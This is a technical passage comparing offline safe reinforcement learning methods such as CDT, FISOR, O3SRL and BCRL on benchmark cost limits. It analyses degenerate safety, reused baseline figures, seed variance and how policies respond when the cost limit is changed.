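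The table shows the number of tasks on which each method's normalized cost was at most 1. It also shows on how many of those tasks the method's normalized reward was 0.05 or less, which suggests degenerate safety.

| Method | Tasks within the limit, of 38 | Of these, reward at most 0.05 | Remaining passes | Highest normalized cost on any task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 31 | 3 | 28 | 3.38 |
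| CDT | 21 | 0 | 21 | 2.53 |
| CPQ | 20 | 14 | 6 | 12.51 |
| BEAR-Lag | 14 | 8 | 6 | 7.78 |
| COptiDICE | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8.61 |
| BCQ-Lag | 8 | 0 | 8 | 18.21 |
| BC-All | 7 | 0 | 7 | 13.10 |

CPQ ranks third by the number of tasks on which it met the limit, but it ties with BEAR-Lag for last when passes with low reward are excluded. It met the limit on all nine MetaDrive driving tasks, but its reward was below zero on each. On a task in which a car-like robot must press buttons, it earned a reward of 0.37 but incurred 12.5 times the permitted cost. Liu and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to cost estimates that are too low on some tasks and too high on others.

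BC-Safe, one of the simplest methods, was also the most reliable. It doesn't estimate future costs, so it cannot underestimate them. It discards every episode over the limit, which predictably lowers its reward. CDT earned more reward on 15 of the 18 tasks where both methods met the limit.

BC-Safe failed on seven tasks even though every episode it learned from was within the limit and the environment had not changed. Its average cost was 3.38 times the limit on the harder of Safety-Gymnasium's two circling tasks for a car, and 3.25 times the limit on a MetaDrive task with difficult roads and sparse traffic. Small copying errors probably took the policy into states that the safe episodes did not contain, where it made further errors. Some logged episodes may also have stayed within the limit by chance, like the five corridor trips on which the hospital robot met no trolley, so copying their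 actions would not reliably keep the cost within the limit.

Episode length seems to matter too. Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym both have circling tasks, with definitions that Liu and colleagues describe as almost identical. Across seven methods and four such tasks in each simulator, 9 of 28 combinations met the limit in Bullet-Safety-Gym and 4 of 28 in Safety-Gymnasium. Liu and colleagues suggest that Safety-Gymnasium's longer episodes and shorter time steps explain the difference. This fits the theory of cost critics, in which errors add up over more steps. However, the simulators also use different robots, so the comparison does not isolate episode length.

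The number of tasks on which a policy meets the limit depends heavily on normalized costs close to 1. CDT met the limit on 21 tasks, but that count would fall to 16 if the threshold were 0.90 instead of 1, and rise to 24 if it were 1.10. CDT's cost of 1.07 on BallCircle counts as a violation and its cost of 0.98 on DroneCircle does not, although a difference of 0.09 could easily be due to chance.

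A method can also pass in this table without meeting all three limits. Suppose its normalized cost is 2.0 at the lowest limit, 0.6 at the middle one and 0.3 at the highest. The average is 0.97, so the method passes even though its cost at the lowest limit is twice the allowed amount.

### Twenty-six tasks with limits of 10 and 5

Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on 26 of the 38 tasks, with a single strict limit of 10 per episode in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 in each of the other two simulators. They used three seeds and 20 episodes per seed. One of their baselines was TREBI, which uses a diffusion model to generate whole trajectories and steers it towards safe ones.

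| Method | Tasks within the limit, of 26 | Of these, reward at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 26 | 3 |
| CPQ | 13 | 12 |
| CDT | 8 | 1 |
| TREBI | 5 | 2 |
| COptiDICE | 2 | 0 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation of the whole log | 0 | 0 |

CPQ passed thirteen tasks, but its reward exceeded 0.05 on only one of them, CarPush1, where a car-like robot pushes an object. Even there it made very little progress, with a reward of 0.08. The other twelve were the nine driving tasks and three tasks with the four-legged robot.

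FISOR, too, met the limit on three tasks while earning almost no reward. These were the two button tasks (−0.02 and 0.01) and the swimming task (−0.04). On the other 23 tasks, it met the limit and earned more than a negligible reward. No other method in the table did both on nearly as many tasks.

FISOR aims for zero violations but still had some on 19 of the 26 tasks. Its highest normalized cost was 0.89, on CarPush2, which is an average of 8.9 cost points per episode. On CarGoal1 the average was 8.3 points. These averages are within the benchmark's limit but would violate a hard constraint.

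The pass mark also favours methods that aim for zero cost. A method with a soft constraint tries to earn as much reward as the limit allows. Where reward and cost rise together, the best permitted policy has a cost exactly at the limit, so a small error can produce a violation. TREBI failed on CarRun with a normalized cost of 1.01 and on CarPush1 with 1.03. FISOR aims for zero cost without using the limit, so it can miss its target by as much as the full limit and still pass. That margin is a real safety advantage, but it means the table compares methods that were solving different problems. Most of the soft-constraint failures were too large for this difference to explain. BCQ-Lag averaged 11.4 times the limit in Safety-Gymnasium, and COptiDICE averaged 10.3 times the limit in MetaDrive.

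FISOR's record of 26 out of 26 does not cover some of the hardest tasks in the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues left out all eight tasks with the point robot, two of the five velocity tasks, and the two Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which a car drives in circles. In the benchmark's own table, all seven methods exceeded the limit on four tasks, and Zheng and colleagues left out three of them: the two circling tasks for the car and the harder button task for the point robot.

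### FOCAL and LSPC

Keswani and colleagues tested FOCAL under the same limits, again on 26 tasks. Their selection drops the two tasks in which a car pushes an object and adds the hopping and walking robots. The point robot and the two difficult circling tasks are again missing.

FOCAL met the limit on all 26 tasks, but its reward was at most 0.05 on two of them. Its average cost was above zero on 16 of the tasks. Like FISOR, it therefore meets the benchmark's soft constraint more reliably than the hard constraint it is designed for. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's criterion measures average episode cost and does not test whether every state was safe.

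| Group of tasks | Reward, FISOR | Reward, FOCAL | Normalized cost, FISOR | Normalized cost, FOCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| MetaDrive | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

In the first two groups, FOCAL earned clearly more reward at a similar or slightly higher cost. In MetaDrive, it earned no more reward than FISOR but had nearly three times the cost. On five of the nine driving tasks, its normalized cost was between 0.79 and 0.94, which leaves little margin below the limit.

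The same table includes LSPC, the method of Koirala and colleagues, which trains its cost estimate with a loss that discourages underestimates. It met the limit on 15 of the 26 tasks, and none of those passes had a reward near zero. All but one of its eleven failures were moderate, with costs between 1.17 and 2.16 times the limit. On the easier of the two button tasks, the cost was 3.36 times the limit. LSPC met the limit on all five velocity tasks but failed on all four navigation tasks and six of the nine driving tasks.

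### O3SRL: choosing among a few fixed penalties

Reachability is not the only way to reach low average costs. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, return to the Lagrange multiplier, which sets a price on cost. Their method, O3SRL, folds the cost into the reward, so that an ordinary offline algorithm can do the learning:

$$r' = r-\lambda\,\bigl(c-(1-\gamma)\kappa\bigr)$$

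The term (1 − γ)κ is the portion of the limit allotted to a single step. With a limit of 5 and γ at 0.99, it is 0.05. If λ is 5, the reward falls by 4.75 for a step with a cost of 1 and rises by 0.25 for a step without a cost. If λ is 0, cost has no effect on the reward.

A conventional method adjusts λ continuously in response to the estimated cost of the current policy. O3SRL instead picks λ from a short list, in most experiments five values between 0 and 5. Training then repeats three steps:

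1. Draw a value of λ from the list, according to its current probability, and recompute the logged rewards with it.
2. Improve the policy with ten updates of TD3+BC, an offline algorithm that maximizes estimated reward while staying close to the logged actions.
3. Adjust the probability of the chosen value with EXP3, an algorithm designed for repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs. Values that lead to a low estimated total of r′ become more likely.

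The third step enforces the limit. When a policy's cost is too high, a large λ produces a low total, so large values of λ become more frequent and the policy learns to avoid cost.

Chemingui and colleagues prove that a version of this procedure comes close to the best trade-off between reward and cost. The error shrinks with more rounds, more values of λ and a better offline algorithm, whose own error depends on how well the log covers good behaviour. The proof assumes that the algorithm finds a near-optimal policy in every round and that the result is an average over all rounds. The version they tested makes ten updates per round and keeps only the last policy, so the guarantee does not apply to it directly. The totals also remain estimates from logged data.

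The main experiment used the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks with a cost limit of 5. Two of the baselines, CCAC and CAPS, are designed to adapt to different limits.

| Method | Tasks within the limit, of 8 |
|---|---|
| O3SRL | 8 |
| CAPS | 6 |
| FISOR | 6 |
| CPQ | 5 |
| CCAC | 4 |
| CDT | 2 |
| BC-Safe | 1 |
| BEAR-Lag | 1 |
| COptiDICE | 1 |

O3SRL met a cost limit of 10 on six of seven further Safety-Gymnasium tasks. It exceeded the limit on PointCircle1, with a normalized cost of 1.31. CAPS met the limit on five of the seven tasks, and FISOR and CCAC each met it on four.

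O3SRL's results depend on the largest λ in its list, which Chemingui and colleagues could discover only by using the simulator. When they lowered the maximum from 5 to 2, the method exceeded the limit on five of the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, and normalized cost on DroneCircle rose from 0.23 to 13.32. With a maximum of 10, it stayed within the limit on all eight tasks, but most rewards were lower.

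They also tested whether the penalty needs to be chosen adaptively. On DroneCircle with a limit of 5, they trained a separate policy with the penalty fixed at each of the five values. The second-largest value gave a reward of 0.47 and a cost of 0.00, compared with 0.49 and 0.23 for O3SRL, so a well-chosen fixed penalty was about as good on this task. The adaptive method's advantage is that nobody has to know the right value in advance. The third-largest value, which is only slightly smaller than the second, gave 2.47 times the permitted cost.

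### Copied baselines and repeated tests

Several of these tables appear to confirm one another, so it is worth checking which results are independent.

Keswani and colleagues write that they used the benchmark's implementations for five baselines and the official code for FISOR. Zheng and colleagues also used 24 of their 26 tasks. On those 24 tasks, all 288 average rewards and costs for the six methods are identical in the two papers to the second decimal place. New training runs would hardly ever match so exactly, so the averages almost certainly come from Zheng and colleagues' earlier table. Reusing them is reasonable, since the limits are the same, but the two papers therefore contain only one test of these baselines.

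The standard deviations in the newer table are a more serious problem. For the five older baselines, nearly all of them match those in the benchmark's original table, which used other limits. For CPQ's cost on CarButton1, for example, Liu and colleagues give 9.66 ± 5.71, Zheng and colleagues give 40.06 without a standard deviation, and Keswani and colleagues give 40.06 ± 5.71. For plain imitation, the standard deviations match those of BC-Safe, a different method. The standard deviations therefore don't show how much the baselines varied under the limits of 10 and 5.

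Chemingui and colleagues (2025), by contrast, obtained new figures for their baselines. They used the same eight tasks and the same limit of 5 as Zheng and colleagues (2024), so their results can be used to check the earlier ones. The table gives normalized costs from both groups' tests.

| Task | CPQ, 2024 | CPQ, 2025 | FISOR, 2024 | FISOR, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 13.67 | 2.20 | 0.00 | 1.28 |
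| CarRun | 10.49 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| DroneRun | 7.95 | 2.35 | 0.55 | 2.52 |
| AntRun | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| BallCircle | 4.37 | 1.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CarCircle | 4.48 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| DroneCircle | 1.29 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| AntCircle | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

CPQ met the limit on two tasks in the first test and five in the second. Its cost on CarCircle fell from more than four times the limit to zero, with a reward of 0.71, one of the best safe results on that task. FISOR met the limit on eight tasks in the first test and six in the second. COptiDICE was much more consistent, meeting the limit only on CarRun in both tests.

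FISOR's worst results in the new tests were on tasks that Zheng and colleagues had not included. Its normalized costs were 14.9 on PointCircle1 and 18.0 on PointCircle2, or about 149 and 180 cost points per episode against a limit of 10. On the walking robot, also missing from the original selection, Chemingui and colleagues measured a normalized cost of 1.92, and Keswani and colleagues measured 0.97. Both groups used the released code. Zheng and colleagues had chosen FISOR's settings for their own 26 tasks, so better settings for the point robot may exist. But someone training FISOR on a new task would also lack settings chosen for that task.

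Zheng and colleagues call FISOR the only method that meets the limit on all tasks, and Chemingui and colleagues say the same of O3SRL on their set of eight. Each claim is correct for the table that accompanies it, but across the fifteen tasks that Chemingui and colleagues tested, FISOR met the limit on ten and O3SRL on fourteen. These results include no comparable independent test of O3SRL or FOCAL, so the evidence for those two methods comes only from their developers' experiments.

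### What an average over three runs hides

The published scores average three trained policies, but a firm would put only one in its cars. The standard deviations sometimes show that at least one of a method's policies exceeded the limit even though the average stayed within it.

FOCAL's cost on CarGoal2 is 0.65 ± 1.10, where the second number is the standard deviation across three training runs. The three costs must add up to 3 × 0.65 = 1.95, and none can be negative. If all three runs had met the limit, none could have been above 1, and the most widely spread costs possible would have been 1, 0.95 and 0. Their standard deviation is

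$$\sqrt{\frac{(1-0.65)^2+(0.95-0.65)^2+(0-0.65)^2}{2}}=0.56$$

The reported value is almost twice as large, so at least one run exceeded the limit. The only costs that fit both published numbers are about 1.9 for one run and almost zero for the other two, so one of the three policies had nearly twice the permitted cost on a task that counts as a pass.

The same calculation finds a failed run on four other tasks in FOCAL's results.

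| Task | Average normalized cost | Reported standard deviation | Largest possible if all three runs met the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal2 | 0.65 | 1.10 | 0.56 |
| CarButton2 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| MetaDrive, easy roads, medium traffic | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| MetaDrive, hard roads, medium traffic | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| MetaDrive, hard roads, sparse traffic | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

FOCAL's averages therefore met the limit on 26 tasks, but every run met it on at most 21 of them. The true number could be lower, because the calculation detects a failed run only when the spread is too large for every run to have met the limit.

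Similarly, O3SRL's cost on DroneRun is 0.68 ± 1.18, which is possible only if two runs had almost no cost and the third reached about twice the limit. One bad run can also make a mostly safe method fail. In the same experiments, CPQ's cost on DroneRun was 2.35 ± 4.08, which means two runs had almost no cost and one reached seven times the limit. CPQ could easily have passed with three other seeds, which may explain part of the difference between its 2024 and 2025 results.

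Even three safe runs are weak evidence that a fourth will be safe. If a method produces a safe policy 80 per cent of the time, three runs will all be safe about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Three safe runs out of three would rule out only failure rates above 63 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Success on many tasks strengthens the case for a method in general, but gives little assurance about any one task.

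The averages also combine each policy's 20 episodes. The main tables do not give the share of episodes that exceeded the limit, which a passenger would probably want to know. Keswani and colleagues come closest to reporting this share when they check how often FOCAL's critic misclassified actions. For that check, they recorded at every step whether a violation occurred then or later in the episode.

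About 16 per cent of all steps on CarCircle came at or before a violation, compared with about 14 per cent on DroneRun and 26 per cent on AntCircle. These shares are not reported but can be calculated from other figures. On CarCircle, for example, the critic approved 12.5 per cent of the steps at or before a violation and 78.1 per cent of the others, and 3 per cent of all approved steps came at or before a violation. Every step at or before a violation belongs to an episode with a violation, so if episodes are equally long, at least the same share of episodes contained one. A violation here means any cost at all, so many of these episodes may still have been within the limit of 5.

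The CarCircle figure conflicts with FOCAL's main results, which give a cost of 0.00 ± 0.00 on that task. With a limit of 5, a score that rounds to 0.00 means an average cost below 0.025 points per episode. If each violation costs a full point, that is fewer than one violation per 40 episodes, far fewer than the check implies. The two evaluations must have used different policies or different episodes. FOCAL's perfect score on CarCircle did not hold in a second evaluation by the same researchers in the same simulator.

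## What happens when the cost limit is moved?

A delivery firm that lowers its limit from 10 penalty points per trip to 5 can train a new policy from the same log with the new limit. If its existing policy takes the limit as an input, the firm can instead keep that policy and change the input to 5. Only the second option is a distribution shift at deployment. Retraining tests whether a method works under strict limits as well as loose ones.

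Most published results on different cost limits come from retraining for each limit. Liu and colleagues trained every method in their benchmark except the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) separately for each of three limits.

### Retraining for each limit

Strict cost limits are harder to train for because, as Liu and colleagues explain, few logged episodes are safe and many others offer high rewards at a cost above the limit. They deliberately worsened this imbalance by removing the high-reward episodes from the lower half of the cost range. On the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, methods trained on these "tempting" logs usually earned high rewards at high cost.

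Researchers disagree about how well methods handle different cost limits. Xu and colleagues call constraints-penalized Q-learning (CPQ) robust to them. Zheng and colleagues tried three limits in three environments and found that most soft-constraint methods were highly sensitive to the choice. A smaller limit sometimes led to a higher final cost.

The two tests used different tasks, and the torque data of Xu and colleagues was favourable to CPQ. CPQ's design also suggests an untested explanation for how a stricter limit could backfire. As the limit falls, every action fails CPQ's cost check in more states, so the policy gets no guidance in those states.

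FISOR has no cost limit to set, so it produces the same policy whatever limit the firm chooses. Its compliance at other limits can therefore be calculated from its existing results. If the limits of 10 and 5 in its main test were halved, the same policies would exceed the new limits on five of the 26 tasks. On CarPush2, for example, the normalized cost would rise from 0.89 to 1.78.

### Does the cost follow the limit?

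If a method with a soft constraint works as intended, its policies should incur less cost when the limit is lower. Comparing two published tables gives a rough check, because they cover the same tasks at different limits. Zheng and colleagues used limits of 10 in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere. The check assumes that Liu and colleagues averaged over limits of 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 elsewhere.

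COptiDICE's normalized cost on DroneRun was 13.77 at a limit of 5, which is a raw cost of about 69 points per episode. If retraining with looser limits left the raw cost at 69, the average normalized cost would be:

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{69}{10}+\frac{69}{20}+\frac{69}{40}\right)=4.0$$

Liu and colleagues report a normalized cost (raw cost divided by the limit) of 4.15 at the looser limit, compared with 13.77 at the strict limit. If the raw cost had risen in proportion to the limit, the normalized cost would have stayed at 13.77. If the raw cost had not changed, the normalized cost would have fallen to 0.29 times its value at the strict limit, or about 3.99. The same factor of 0.29 applies to every task.

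| Method and task | Normalized cost at the strict limit | Prediction if raw cost is unchanged | Average at the looser limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| COptiDICE, DroneRun | 13.77 | 4.02 | 4.15 |
| COptiDICE, CarButton2 | 3.40 | 0.99 | 1.59 |
| COptiDICE, CarGoal1 | 2.81 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Imitation of the whole log, DroneRun | 5.21 | 1.52 | 2.13 |
| Imitation of the whole log, medium roads, sparse traffic | 1.74 | 0.51 | 3.34 |
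| CPQ, BallRun | 13.67 | 3.99 | 1.27 |
| CPQ, CarCircle | 4.48 | 1.31 | 0.33 |

On the 24 tasks where COptiDICE had any cost, its reported figure ranged from 0.66 times the prediction (CarGoal1) to 1.60 times (CarButton2), and on 15 of them it was within 20 per cent of the prediction. If its cost had changed in proportion to the limit, the figure would have been 3.4 times the prediction.

Plain imitation is a control because it never uses the limit, so its raw cost should differ between the two sets of experiments only through chance and training details. Yet its reported figures range from 0.6 to 6.6 times the prediction. They are at least 2.5 times the prediction on seven of the 26 tasks, and five of those seven are MetaDrive driving tasks. Differences between the two sets of experiments can therefore be as large as the effect the check is meant to detect, at least in MetaDrive.

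The standard deviations also suggest that COptiDICE's policies incurred the same cost at every limit on Safety-Gymnasium's four circling tasks. If a policy has the same raw cost at three limits in the ratio 1:2:4, its normalized costs are in the ratio 4:2:1, and their standard deviation is 53 per cent of their mean. The reported standard deviations for COptiDICE on these tasks are 53, 54, 53 and 53 per cent of the mean. Much smaller values elsewhere in the table, such as 0.10 for COptiDICE on DroneRun, don't count against this reading. Plain imitation has equally small ones on some tasks, although its normalized cost must vary with the limit, so some of the published deviations evidently leave out the differences between limits.

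Together, the figures suggest that COptiDICE barely responded to the limit on these tasks, even when retrained. A cost estimate that is far too low would explain this. If the estimate is below even the strictest limit, the Lagrange multiplier falls to zero at every limit, so training produces much the same policy.

CPQ doesn't fit this pattern. On BallRun, its average of 1.27 across the three looser limits means its raw cost at a limit of 10 was at most 38, even if it had no cost at the other two. At a limit of 5, its raw cost was 68. That looks like the reversal Zheng and colleagues describe, but when Chemingui and colleagues repeated the test at a limit of 5, CPQ's raw cost was 11. Its results vary too much between experiments to show how it responds to the limit.

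### CDT: asking for a reward and a cost

The cost limit in CDT can be changed without retraining because it is an input to the network. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes labeling each step in the training data with the total reward and total cost from that step to the end of the episode. The network learns to imitate the drivers' logged actions, given these two labels and the recent states and actions. In use, the firm supplies a target reward and a cost limit as the starting values. After each step, the program subtracts the reward and cost just received and passes the remainders to the network.

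Suppose the firm sets targets of 60 for reward and 10 for cost. If the car passes too close to another vehicle, the cost target falls to 9, and the network then imitates drivers who went on to incur a cost of 9. To lower the limit, the firm starts the next trip with a cost target of 5.

The reward and cost targets can conflict. Suppose the best logged trip with a cost of at most 5 points earned a reward of 60, and trips that earned 90 had a cost of about 30. No logged trip matches a request for a reward of 90 and a cost of 5, so training does not determine which target the network should miss. If it follows the reward target, the car drives like the drivers who incurred 30 points. The conflict can also grow during the trip. If the car drives at the safe pace and has earned 30 by the halfway point, the remaining reward target is 60, twice what the safe driver earned in the second half.

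CDT addresses this by adding relabelled episodes to the log:

1. Pick a cost between the lowest and highest logged totals, and a reward higher than any logged episode achieved at that cost.
2. Find the most rewarding logged episode whose cost is no higher than the chosen cost.
3. Add a constant to each of its labels so that the episode starts with the chosen reward and cost.

In the example, the best safe trip had a reward of 60 and a cost of 4. Relabelling adds 30 to its reward labels and 1 to its cost labels, so the network learns to respond to the impossible request with the best safe driving in the log. This gives the cost target priority over the reward target. Relabelling would also select lucky episodes, in which poor driving happened to earn a high reward at low cost, so CDT filters outliers and draws on several episodes near the best one.

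In the paper's tests on five running and circling tasks with a cost limit of 10, CDT met the limit on every task, with an average normalized cost of 0.72. Without the relabelled episodes, it exceeded the limit on every task, with an average of 1.54. In another experiment, the cost target stayed fixed while the reward target rose. CDT with relabelling stayed within the limit, but without relabelling the cost kept rising and eventually exceeded it.

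The paper also tested finished policies with different cost targets. For targets within the range of logged costs, CDT's actual cost rose and fell with the target and stayed below it. For targets higher than any logged cost, the actual cost levelled off. A simpler policy, which imitated the log and received the target as part of the state, worked for targets within the range. For higher targets, its cost rose sharply on CarRun and its reward fell on the other tasks.

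Setting the limit above the logged range is less dangerous than lowering it, since every logged episode would comply with the higher limit. Results at a lower limit are worse. Zheng and colleagues also included the five tasks in their test, where they gave CDT a limit of 5.

| Task | Raw cost, limit of 10 | Raw cost, limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| AntRun | 8.3 | 9.4 |
| CarCircle | 8.5 | 11.0 |
| CarRun | 4.5 | 5.5 |
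| DroneCircle | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| DroneRun | 5.8 | 1.5 |

With half the limit, the cost fell on two tasks and rose slightly on three. Four of the five policies exceeded the halved limit. The comparison is imperfect because the two papers used different logs.

The raw-cost check gives similarly mixed results for CDT. On seven of the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, its average at the looser limits is well above the prediction for an unchanged cost, so the policies do seem to use a larger allowance. On five of the six Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks in both tables, the average is below the prediction. Lowering the limit did not lower the cost on CarButton2, where CDT's normalized cost was 12.87 at a limit of 10, or about 129 points per episode.

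### B2R: treating the cost target as a ceiling

*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to CDT treating its cost limit like its reward target, as a value to aim for, when a policy should be free to stay well below the limit. CDT's ordinary training data labels each episode with the exact cost it incurred. A policy given a limit of 10 therefore learns mainly from episodes that cost exactly 10 and so only just complied, and the log may contain few of them.

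B2R first removes every episode whose total cost is above the limit. It then raises the cost labels of the rest so that each episode's labels start at the limit. With a limit of 10, an episode with a total cost of 4 has 6 added to every label, so its labels run from 10 down to 6 instead of from 4 to 0. B2R applies this shift to all safe episodes, while CDT's relabelling applies it only to the best ones.

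In CDT's original data, the label is the cost that the driver went on to incur. After the shift, it is the remaining allowance, which is the limit minus the cost so far. The program also passes the remaining allowance to the network in deployment, so the label has the same meaning there as in training.

Su and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a simplified driving task that rewards speed and penalizes any speed above 10. A policy trained only on driving at exactly 10 kept overcorrecting and often exceeded the limit. B2R also learned from slower driving and stayed below it. Su and colleagues report that B2R met the cost limit on 35 of the 38 benchmark tasks.

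B2R gives up CDT's flexibility to achieve this. It fixes the cost limit before training, removes episodes based on that limit, and gives every remaining episode the same starting allowance. A trained B2R policy might respond sensibly to a lower starting allowance, since its training includes low remaining allowances late in episodes, but it is not trained to start an episode with one.

### Switching, conditioning and planning

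Three other methods adjust to the limit in different ways:

- **Constraint-adaptive policy switching (CAPS)** trains several policies and switches between them according to the remaining allowance.
- **Constraint-conditioned actor-critic (CCAC)** trains a generative model of the logged behaviour that takes the remaining allowance as an input, and samples from it while training the policy.
- **TREBI** applies the limit when it steers its diffusion model towards safe trajectories, so the limit can change without retraining the model.

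Zheng and colleagues tested TREBI at cost limits of 10 and 5. Its average normalized cost was 1.36 in Safety-Gymnasium, the lowest of the soft-constraint methods there. It was 2.45 in Bullet-Safety-Gym and 3.18 in MetaDrive. Planning for a cost limit evidently does not ensure that the executed trajectory stays within it.

### A feasible region for every remaining budget

In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) extend reachability to soft constraints. FISOR checks whether a policy can avoid every violation from a given state, whereas their method, budget-conditioned reachability (BCRL), checks whether a policy can keep the expected future cost within the remaining budget.

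BCRL learns a cost critic Q\*(s, a), the lowest expected future cost that is possible after taking action a in state s, and the corresponding value V\*(s) for the best action. With a remaining budget δ, the policy may take an action only if:

$$Q^*(s,a)\le\delta$$

The critic does not depend on the limit or the reward, so the same critic can be used with any limit. For the hospital robot, the critic gives the main hall a value of 1 and the corridor a value of 11. A limit of 5 therefore permits only the hall, while a limit of 12 permits both routes.

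The program must also update the budget after each step. If the environment has no randomness, the program subtracts the cost just incurred and divides the result by the discount factor γ to offset the discounting of later costs. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that, in this case, a deterministic policy stays within the limit if and only if it takes only permitted actions.

This update fails when outcomes are random. Suppose the robot enters the corridor with a budget of 12 and pays 1 point for close passes. One time in five, a trolley then comes out and a collision costing 50 points is unavoidable. The robot has 11 points left and no permitted action. BCRL therefore uses a different update:

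$$\delta'=V^*(s')+\frac{\delta-Q^*(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

The second term is the slack, the amount by which the budget exceeds the lowest expected cost. Here it is 12 − 11 = 1, ignoring discounting. If the trolley appears, the new budget is 50 + 1 = 51. If the corridor is clear, it is 0 + 1 = 1. The average is 0.2 × 51 + 0.8 × 1 = 11, which is the original 12 minus the 1 point already incurred.

The budget rises after bad luck and falls after good luck, and only its average stays within the limit. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that every policy restricted to permitted actions meets the limit in expectation, provided the limit is at least the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve. An individual trip can still exceed the limit several times over. Like CPQ's filter, the rule can be stricter than necessary. With a budget of 5, it forbids even occasional use of the corridor.

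The proof applies to exact values of Q\*, but in practice BCRL learns Q\* from the log. If none of the logged trips through the corridor had a collision, BCRL would permit the corridor at a budget of 5.

To train a policy for all budgets at once, BCRL pairs each logged step with a random budget between the action's estimated cost and the highest possible total. A corridor trip with an estimated cost of 11 appears with budgets of 11 and above, but never with a budget of 5. An ordinary offline algorithm then treats the budget as part of the state and learns from this enlarged log to maximize reward. BCRL adds no penalty for choosing forbidden actions, because such an algorithm already tends to choose actions like those in its data.

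### Results for adjustable methods

Brahmanage and Kumar compared BCRL with CDT, CAPS, CCAC and LSPC on all 38 tasks, using the benchmark's three limits.

| Method | Tasks within the limit, of 38 | Of these, reward at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| BCRL | 38 | 3 |
| CAPS | 34 | 5 |
| CCAC | 22 | 12 |
| CDT | 21 | 0 |
| LSPC | 20 | 2 |

BCRL is the only method in the table that met the limit on every task, and it didn't need retraining for each limit. But these scores are again averages over three limits, which can hide violations at the strictest one. BCRL also came close to the limit on several tasks, with normalized costs of 0.99 on the swimming task, 0.98 on CarRun and 0.97 on BallCircle.

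BCRL's results also depend on its cost expectile, a setting that controls how closely the critic approaches the lowest logged cost. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 increased the normalized cost on BallRun from 0.07 to 3.09. On the hopping robot, the same change lowered the cost from 1.19 to 0.80, so neither value kept both tasks within the limit. A firm without a simulator would struggle to find the right value.

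The choice of which policy to test matters in the same way. Brahmanage and Kumar tested the final policy from each LSPC training run. The original LSPC experiments evaluated policies in the simulator every 20,000 training steps, so they could select a good one. When Brahmanage and Kumar selected the best policy from each run for both methods, every task had a safe result.

Chemingui and colleagues, who developed CAPS, tested three of these methods on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks at a stricter limit of 5.

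| Method | Tasks within the limit, average over the three looser limits | Tasks within the limit, limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CAPS | 7 | 6 |
| CCAC | 7 | 4 |
| CDT | 5 | 2 |

All three methods did worse at the stricter limit, though CAPS did only slightly worse. The two columns come from different experiments, but the pattern agrees with CDT's results in the test by Zheng and colleagues. An adjustable policy can be given a limit of either 5 or 40, but it may be less likely to meet the limit of 5.

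Brahmanage and Kumar trained BCRL on about two years of real ship movements in the Singapore Strait, with a cost for coming within 555 metres of another vessel. They tested it in a simulator that replays the recorded paths of the other ships.

| | Share of time steps too close to another vessel | Trips that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Human captains | 30% | 100% |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% |
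| LSPC | 17% | 23% |
| CCAC | 11% | 0% |

CCAC had the fewest close encounters but never reached its destination, another case of degenerate safety. Of the trained policies, BCRL reached its destination most often, and it was slightly safer than the captains. But the other ships could not react to it, and the comparison does not show how BCRL's behaviour changes with the cost limit.

### Limits below anything in the log

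Suppose every trip in the delivery firm's log had a cost of at least 6 points, and the firm now wants a limit of 3. No logged trip meets the new limit, so the adjustable methods lack training data for it, though in different ways.

CDT's training data contains no trip that starts with a cost label of 3. Relabelling does not help, because it picks costs only from the logged range and needs a logged episode that meets the limit. B2R's filter would remove the entire log. BCRL pairs each action only with budgets at or above its estimated cost, so if every logged action in a state has an estimated cost above 3, the policy is never trained on that state with a budget of 3. All three networks would still output an action if given the number 3, but nothing in their training makes that action safe.

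Methods with a cost critic can combine parts of different trips, so they may be able to meet a limit that no logged trip met. Suppose some drivers incurred no cost before a certain junction and 6 points after it, while others did the reverse. No complete trip cost less than 6, but a policy that follows the first group to the junction and the second group from there might cost nothing. A critic trained with the Bellman equation can estimate the cost of this combined route, so BCRL could learn to meet a limit of 3 from such a log.

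The combination works only if the second half starts in the state where the first half ends. If the first group reached the junction at high speed and the second group left it slowly, the policy would arrive in a state from which no careful driver continued. The critic might still predict a total cost of zero, and no logged trip would show that the prediction was wrong.

A firm also cannot tell from the log whether a limit of 3 is achievable. Traffic may make 6 close passes unavoidable, or the drivers may have been careless. BCRL's guarantee holds only if the limit is achievable. Brahmanage and Kumar tested a small grid world where they could compute the best policy exactly, and found that no policy met the limit once the robot's movements became too unreliable. A firm with only a log would have to rely on the learned critic to recognize such a case.

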